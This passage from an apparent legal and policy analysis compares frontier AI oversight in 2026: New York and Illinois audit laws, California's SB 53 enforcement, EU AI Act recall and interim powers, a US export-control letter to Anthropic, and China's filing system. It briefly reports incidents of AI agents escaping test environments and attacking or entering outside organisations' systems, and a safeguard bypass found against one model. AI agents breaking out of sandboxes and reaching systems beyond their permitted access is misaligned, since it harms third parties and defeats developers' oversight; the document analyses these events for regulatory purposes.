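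Section 1429 could still change the system quite a lot. Under it, the office could plausibly require a large developer to report each planned training run above the threshold, with an estimate of its size and a copy of the risk assessment. This reporting requirement would give New York advance notice of individual models without a new statute, but the office still could not refuse a run. According to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Governor Kathy Hochul has said that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Requiring a kill switch would probably take another act of the legislature.

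### Audits in New York and Illinois

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, has proposed a different addition. His bill S10373, *Act to amend the general business law and the public officers law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would require every large developer to hire an outside verifier each year. The verifier would report whether the developer had followed its framework, where the framework was too unclear to check, and whether the developer's public statements matched the findings. The developer could not make the verifier's payment depend on the result.

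Under S10373, New York would license the auditors of AI developers but not the developers themselves. From 2029, a developer could use only verifiers that the state office had accredited for their expertise and independence. The office could refuse or revoke accreditation. Gounardes introduced the bill on May 15, 2026, and it appears to have gone no further than the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology. If it does not pass by the end of 2026, when New York's two-year legislative session ends, it will have to be reintroduced.

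Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a bill history that the report has attributed to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

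An audit means the state no longer has to take a company's word that it followed the framework it wrote for itself. But the audit doesn't improve the framework, so an auditor can truthfully report full compliance with a weak one.

Neither California's abandoned draft nor S10373 would suspend a developer's right to operate after a bad audit. The report would serve as evidence, and the Attorney General would still have to sue for a penalty. Under the California draft, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing. Under S10373, the developer would keep the full report for five years and let the office or the Attorney General inspect it on request, and the verifier would publish a summary.

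If Illinois follows the same pattern, a failed audit there will lead to bad publicity and perhaps a fine. For an audit to work as a licence, a developer would need a clean report before it could start or continue, and an official would need the power to reject a poor one. An annual audit is also badly timed for that, because it covers a past year in which a company may already have trained and released several models.

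### The enforcement record so far

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, seven months after it took effect. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company.

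Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. The definitions make that conclusion understandable. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks among catastrophic dangers, but harm from one counts only if it reaches the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The deception clause has no such minimum, and an agent's escape from a test environment comes fairly close to what it covers. But the clause requires deception of the developer and evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk, and an agent can exploit a flaw in the test environment without deceiving anyone. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

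The other duties did not help much either. No transparency report was due, because the models were experimental and unreleased. For the same reasons, New York's act would not have covered the attack even if it had been in force.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

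The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition law and the civil code's provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still be part of the case, since the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes. But the omission makes sense because Bonta wants an injunction and an order to abate the nuisance as well as penalties, and SB 53 provides only for penalties. If he wins, a court could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which would amount to a stop power. That power would come from laws that apply to any business, and only after the state had proved its case.

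*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. No court has ruled on the accusation, but it points to a practical difference between disclosure and licensing. Under SB 53, a company can keep operating while the state tries to obtain its documents, whereas delay hurts a licence applicant, who doesn't get the licence while withholding information. California appears to have collected no penalties under the act in its first eleven months.

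New York and Illinois have no record yet, because their laws take effect on January 1, 2027. New York is still setting up its office, known as DIGIT. Spangler reports that the office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026, naming Marc Gilman, a compliance lawyer, as deputy director. The registration portal opened on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). From January 1, any large developer that operates a frontier model in New York without a statement on file will be breaking the law, subject to a penalty of $1,000 a day once the office has held a hearing.

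## The European Union: notification, recall, and what prior approval would require

The EU's AI Act gives officials stronger powers than any of the three state laws. The European Commission can examine a model's weights, demand better safeguards and force the model off the European market. But a company does not need permission to train or start selling a general-purpose model, so the Commission has to find a reason to intervene and do so in time.

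### From the threshold to the duties

A provider, meaning the company that develops a model and places it on the market, must notify the Commission if the model crosses the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold. According to *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since companies plan their compute in advance, the notice may fall due before training begins.

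The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold. It doesn't have to describe any safety measures, and the company need not wait for a reply.

A provider can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the argument is too weak, the Commission rejects it and the model stays in the top tier. The Commission therefore rules on the merits of each case, possibly before the model's release, but its decision settles only which duties apply. A provider whose argument is rejected may still train and sell the model.

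The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Article 53 requires providers of every general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, providers must run model evaluations with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that they must also report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

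Most of the large developers have chosen to meet these duties through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it by May 2026 and Meta had not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, generally before they place the model on the market. The report's contents resemble those of a licence application, but the company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable and can release the model without waiting for the Office to respond.

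Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a company outside the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Act doesn't keep the model off the market while the Commission decides, so this isn't prior approval, even though the company has to satisfy an official. If it fails to do so, it risks enforcement later.

### Whether a "request" binds

If the Commission doubts that a provider is complying, it can demand documents under Article 91. If those are not enough, the AI Office may evaluate the model under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk.

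The European Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93. The Commission may "request" that a provider meet its documentation duties, mitigate a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers customers who already have the model.

A request normally leaves the recipient free to refuse, but this one does not. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. A request with a fine of that size behind it is an order. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or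 access, but the article sets the same 3 percent for those too.)

The threat of a fine is weaker against a company with small sales. Three percent of turnover exceeds €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue would risk at most €15 million per fine. It might accept that rather than lose the European market. The Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing, and the company could ask the Court of Justice to reduce or cancel each fine.

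Article 93 is drafted a little oddly. The clause on ordering compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 (the latter requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative) but omits the safety duties in Article 55. To order a particular safeguard, the Commission first needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern". The recall clause is subject only to the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate, so on its face the Commission can recall a model without the evaluation it needs to order a safeguard. A court would probably correct for this by asking whether a milder step would have been enough.

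Many cases may never get that far. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their conduct. A binding commitment is closer to a licence condition than California's frameworks are, because an official accepts it and the company cannot rewrite it alone. But the company makes it to end an inquiry, and already had the right to sell the model before the inquiry began.

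Article 93 is therefore a stop power, since the model stays lawfully on sale unless the Commission acts.

### An order before release

On July 20, 2026, the European Commission adopted detailed rules for using these powers in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The rules entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

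The Commission may ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators did, so that the company cannot learn the tests and prepare for them. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any business ties they had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. This access could let officials learn as much about a finished model as a licensing office would.

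The same regulation contains a power closer to a refusal. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

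Such an order could block a model that nobody in Europe has used yet. It still differs from refusing a licence, because the Commission bears the burden of proof and must find an apparent breach of the Act. The order also depends on the Commission learning enough before the launch.

The Commission's power to order interim measures might not survive a challenge in court. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two other EU laws on technology companies, provide for interim measures in the legislation itself, but the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not. Those articles let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and the Commission put interim measures into those rules. Under EU case law, implementing rules may fill in the details of a law but may not add to its substance. A provider could argue that the Commission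 gave itself a new power, and that Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. The Commission could reply that it is only using its Article 93 powers faster, and the question may stay open until a provider sues.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained powers to enforce AI Act obligations on August 2, 2026. In its short guide to them, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

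The AI Office quickly used its mildest formal power, the request for information. It sent the first requests on August 24, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

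By then, the attack on Hugging Face was no longer the only known case of a model breaking out of a test. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On September 11, a Commission spokesperson responded to the OpenAI incidents by pointing out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to the German news site KIberblick, the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

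In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of the report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

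Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The duty to report already applied then, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have fined no provider and restricted no model. That is not surprising after four months. Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases against online platforms under the Digital Services Act also produced no fines in their first year. Staffing may be a bigger problem. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030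 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

### Models still in the laboratory

The summer's incidents involved models in testing, which the Act may not cover. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, extends this exclusion to research aimed at a product.

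Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act is hard to reconcile with the duties in Articles 52 and 55. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the notice under Article 52 can be due before training ends. The Commission told Soares that the risk duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as excluding training, so that the Act begins to apply once a company deploys a system, internally or externally.

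The provisions are consistent if the duties apply only to companies that bring a model to market, but cover what those companies did earlier. Such a company would have to show that it had assessed the risks during training, although nobody could have enforced the duty at the time. On this reading, a company that trained a model and never deployed it would have no duties. The Commission's reading is broader and would let the Commission act during training. The best argument for the broader reading is the notification rule, which would be of little use if the Act did not apply until release.

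Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing products on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

The Act may cover a frontier model that a company uses only for its own work. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Models used for purely internal processes are excepted, unless they pose systemic risk. However, the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use in the Union, so a laboratory in San Francisco that used its model only there might not be covered.

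The research exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world test when an agent reaches another company's servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory to collect data, and nobody planned the escapes. Lawyers quoted in the press have argued that the exclusion puts testing outside the Act, as Constantin reports.

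A legislature that wanted to require approval for training runs would have to amend Article 2(8). Otherwise, developers would argue that the Act did not apply to training.

### The approval the Act already requires

The Act requires a prior check for certain AI systems, but not for general-purpose models. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or identifies people by their faces, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

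For most of the stand-alone uses on the Act's list, the provider assesses its own system and no official makes a decision. In other cases, an independent organisation called a notified body must do the assessment. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that national authorities designate these bodies to check systems before they enter the market, while other authorities check the systems afterwards. A notified body can refuse a certificate, and can later suspend, restrict or withdraw one. The third-party route therefore works much like a licence, though the notified body is often a private company.

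Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office is now also responsible for pre-market assessments of high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, if those systems need a third-party assessment. The Commission must have notified bodies carry out these assessments on its behalf.

Few systems will go through this check. Article 75 leaves out AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, unless the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Among stand-alone uses, the Act requires third-party assessment mainly for biometric systems, and usually only if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. Wilson Sonsini reports that the main high-risk duties have also been delayed until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

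A developer may therefore one day need a certificate to sell a face-recognition system built on its model, but not to sell the model itself. A practical reason for the difference is that a notified body can test a finished system against a list of requirements for one purpose, while nobody has yet written a comparable list for a general-purpose model.

### What an approval power would need

The Commission could not add an approval power on its own. It can adjust the threshold and the criteria for systemic risk, but these only determine which models fall into the top tier. A ban on training without permission would need an amending regulation. The Commission would have to propose it, and it would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council could approve it by qualified majority, so no single government could veto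 it.

The latest amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, shows that this can happen quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament adopted its position on June 16, 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading*, 2026), and the changes were in the Commission's online text by late July. But its stated aim was simplification, and it delayed duties instead of adding new pre-release ones. Soares reports that when a journalist asked in September about new safeguards, a Commission spokesperson answered that the EU already had "everything in place".

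The Omnibus did help a future licensing system in one way, by giving the AI Office sole charge of many systems that companies build on their own models. The Office already supervised the models themselves, so it would be the obvious licensing authority if the EU decided to license frontier AI, though a badly stretched one.

EU law also requires each act to rest on a power that the treaties give the Union. The Omnibus rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the internal market. A law creating an approval power would probably rest on the same article. The EU has several approval systems it could copy, and they rest on different treaty powers.

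| Activity | Who gives permission | Main treaty basis |
|---|---|---|
| Selling certain medicines across the EU | Commission, on the European Medicines Agency's advice | Internal market and public health |
| Selling genetically modified food | Commission, on the European Food Safety Authority's advice and after a vote of member states | Internal market, agriculture and public health |
| Running a clinical trial | The member states where it takes place | Internal market and public health |
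| Higher-risk laboratory work with genetically modified microbes | National authorities | Environment |

EU case law firmly supports lawmakers' power to require approval before release. In 2005 the Court of Justice upheld a central authorisation procedure for smoke flavourings in food, ruling that lawmakers may harmonise a market by requiring EU-level approval of each product. A rule requiring the Commission's consent before anyone sells a frontier model in the EU would follow the same pattern.

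Approval before training is harder to justify as an internal-market measure, because a training run puts nothing on the market. In 2000 the Court annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising, ruling that the internal-market power does not give the Union a general power to regulate the market. A law based on it has to remove real obstacles to trade or distortions of competition, or prevent ones that are likely to arise. Lawmakers could argue that 27 different national permits for training would fragment the market, but they would need some evidence that such permits were coming. They could also cite the EU's clinical trials law, which regulates a stage before sale but rests partly on a public health power with no close equivalent for AI.

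The microbe rules are a better match for training in substance, since they require consent for dangerous laboratory work whether or not anyone means to sell the result. But the EU based them on its environmental powers. If no ordinary legal basis fitted, the EU could turn to a fallback clause in its treaties, which covers actions it needs to meet its objectives. Every government in the Council would have to agree to use that clause.

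The EU cannot forbid a training run in Texas, but it could refuse to admit a model to its market if the developer had not obtained European approval before training it. Tying the rule to market access would strengthen its legal basis. The rule would not restrain a developer that was willing to give up European customers, or one that wanted the model only for its own use outside the EU.

A developer could challenge a refusal before the EU courts, where the precautionary principle would help the Commission. In 2002 the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite uncertain science, holding that officials need not wait for proof of harm. But the court also required a proper risk assessment and ruled out action on purely hypothetical risks. A refusal to allow training would rest on forecasts, so the outcome would depend heavily on how well the authority could support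 them.

### Who would decide

EU law limits the powers legislators can give an agency. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to an outside body, but not discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator keep an emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall). It accepted the power because the legislation set detailed conditions for using it.

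A new agency that could refuse training runs whenever it judged them too dangerous would be vulnerable to legal challenge under these rulings. The medicines system avoids the problem by having the agency's experts assess the drug and the Commission take the formal decision. For AI, an even simpler solution is to give the power to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and therefore not subject to the limits on outside agencies.

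Leaving the decision with the Commission can be politically difficult, as it has been for genetically modified food. Member states vote on each application in a committee and have often failed to reach a qualified majority for or against, so the Commission has had to decide alone and take the blame. In 2015 the EU let governments ban the cultivation of approved crops on their own territory. That compromise would work badly for AI, since a country that rejected a model could not easily keep out its effects.

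### Defence and the power to conclude a treaty

An EU approval system could not cover every frontier model. The treaties leave national security to the member states alone, and the AI Act excludes systems for military, defence or national security purposes, as Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* explains. A defence ministry that trained its own frontier model would not need permission under an EU system.

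A private developer that sells a model to both defence ministries and businesses would probably still have to follow EU rules for the model's civilian uses. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in a case about telecoms data, that a government imposing duties on private companies cannot set EU law aside merely by invoking national security.

The same division affects who could join a licensing treaty. The Union can conclude treaties in its own name. The Council authorises the negotiations and concludes the agreement, usually after Parliament consents. The Union alone can conclude a treaty that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope, a principle that dates from a 1971 judgment on road transport. If the EU had already adopted an approval system for private training runs, member states could hardly negotiate separately about it. Their position is stronger under the current Act, because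 Article 2(8) exempts much pre-release activity from the EU's rules.

The Union signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, but that convention does not cover national defence. A licensing treaty could not sensibly leave defence out, since a military training run can produce as dangerous a model as a commercial one. The treaty would therefore probably be a "mixed" agreement, which the Union and the member states join together and each state ratifies under its own constitution. Ratification can take a long time, as with the EU's trade agreement with Canada, a mixed agreement that was signed in 2016 and still lacked several national ratifications nearly a decade later.

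Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for dividing the work. In 1973 the European Atomic Energy Community and its member states without nuclear weapons jointly signed a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and European inspectors do part of the checking. A licensing treaty for AI could divide the work differently, with the Commission deciding whether to license private training runs and each government being responsible for its own military ones.

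## Approval without a licensing law: the United States in 2026 and China's filing system

Officials in both the United States and China have decided which models reach the public, although neither country has a law that licenses frontier models. The US government, unlike the European Commission, has no statute on frontier models to enforce, yet in June 2026 it caused a developer to withdraw two such models within hours. China's rules require only a filing, but companies there reportedly wait for a regulator's approval before they launch a chatbot.

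### An order that disclaims licensing

Federal testing of new models began as a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The accounting firm EY notes that on May 5, 2026, the Trump administration announced similar agreements between several leading developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department.

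President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to turn this practice into a voluntary framework within 60 days. The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government.

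A capability benchmark is a closer proxy for danger than training compute, but regulators could not use it to determine who must apply before a training run begins. This one also covers only one kind of danger, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon would fall outside the framework.

The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the order gives nobody rights to enforce in court. The president could hardly have imposed such a requirement alone. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly have blocked a permit system with no plausible statute behind it.

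### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The Commerce Department sent the company a letter on the evening of June 12. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model, including to foreign employees in its own offices, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

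Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a statement by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the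 one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report.

On June 26, the Commerce Department dropped the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, it withdrew the rest of the requirement, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security.

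Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### What export law can reach

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before controlled goods, software or technology go abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter. It has used these letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. None of those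 letters was as broad as the one to Anthropic.

Mayer Brown explains that the letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second covers items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the ban poorly, because the ban also applied to a Canadian nurse.

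A bigger difficulty is that a customer who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never receives the model. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

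The department could respond that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of replies, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule does not cover machine-readable programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from them. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which a model's answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. That theory would more easily justify controlling dangerous answers than banning the whole model.

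The courts may not settle the matter soon. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the department withdrew the requirement a week later, which may have left the judge with little to decide.

Even if the department is right on all these points, export law does not regulate training within the United States. A company that trains a model in Texas with a staff of citizens and permanent residents exports nothing, however dangerous the model is. It could then use the model for its own work, or sell it to Americans if it could reliably tell them apart from foreigners.

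Export law comes closest to controlling training by restricting who can work on it. Rozenshtein points out that a control on model weights would shut out a laboratory's foreign researchers, perhaps including the ones needed to fix the problem. This could badly slow a training run, but a laboratory with few foreign employees could continue a risky run with little disruption.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

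OpenAI's next release came closer to approval in advance. On June 26, the company offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote that the government had requested the limited release and knew who the partners were, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

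Neither company liked being handled case by case. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both pressed the administration to codify a review process. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On August 4, officials went through it with representatives of more than ten companies, and afterwards it was unclear whether the text was final. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. This is an odd limit, because open models cannot be recalled once they are released.

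Secrecy also favours the companies that were included in the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right has called for the text to be published. It was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

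At the end of September, the administration also obtained a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

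The three US episodes score very differently on the five elements of a licence.

| | Unlawful by default? | Individual official decision? | Before the activity? | Refusal on substance? | Conditions, suspension or revocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | No | Only on whether a model is covered | Yes | No power in the order | No power in the order |
| June 12 letter | Yes, for foreign access to two models | Yes | No for the launch, yes for later access | Yes | Yes |
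| GPT-5.6 request | No | Yes, informally | Yes | Only by persuasion or threat | Only by persuasion or threat |

The Center for American Progress article, also by Conner, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that together they did. People with different politics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation after the two episodes, says events proved its author's early June argument that the order really set up an involuntary preapproval regime. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, concludes that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model.

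The order of events is the best evidence for this view. According to Sacks, the administration made a request, Anthropic refused, and a binding letter followed. Two weeks later OpenAI received its own request and complied. No law required it to, but it had just seen that a refusal could lead to a binding letter. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the system amounts to soft compliance, because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

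The reply is that one emergency order and a voluntary scheme do not amount to a licensing requirement. OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 on its planned date. A developer that wants approval has no form to fill in, published standard to meet or right to a decision with reasons.

This reply is partly wrong. The June 12 letter did impose a licence requirement, and the Commerce Department has a regular procedure for export licence applications, so Anthropic could in principle have applied. It appears to have negotiated instead, which was probably quicker. But an application would still have faced the other two problems. The department had not said how well a model's safeguards must resist attack, and Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to justify a withdrawal, no company could release a new model.

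The reply is also right on a more basic point, that a model stays available if no official objects to it. The government took part in weeks of testing before Fable 5's general release, but nobody had to approve the release. If Amazon's researchers had not found and reported the bypass, the model would have stayed available. A licensing system would have kept it off the market until an official approved it.

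The case of GPT-5.6 is harder to dismiss because OpenAI did wait for approval. For about two weeks, the release worked as it would have under a licence, and the developer bore the delay. But this depended on OpenAI's willingness to comply and on a legal threat that might not have survived in court. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes what OpenAI went through in June and July, but not US law, which would have allowed the next developer to ignore the same request, with uncertain consequences.

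### China's filing duty

China has a standing rule, while the United States has acted case by case. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, as most chatbots arguably could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

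On paper, China's filing requirement is weaker than New York's. The Interim Measures borrow their procedure from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days after its service starts. The regulator then has 30 working days to register a complete filing. Read literally, the procedure only registers services that have already launched. The wording may be this modest because China's Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating new licences through their own rules.

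In practice, the CAC runs a separate filing process for generative AI, and companies treat it as approval before release. Baidu let invited users try its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, when Baidu and several rivals received the first clearances. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting questions directly to the models. An employee of one company told the newspaper that the company had failed on its first attempt without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

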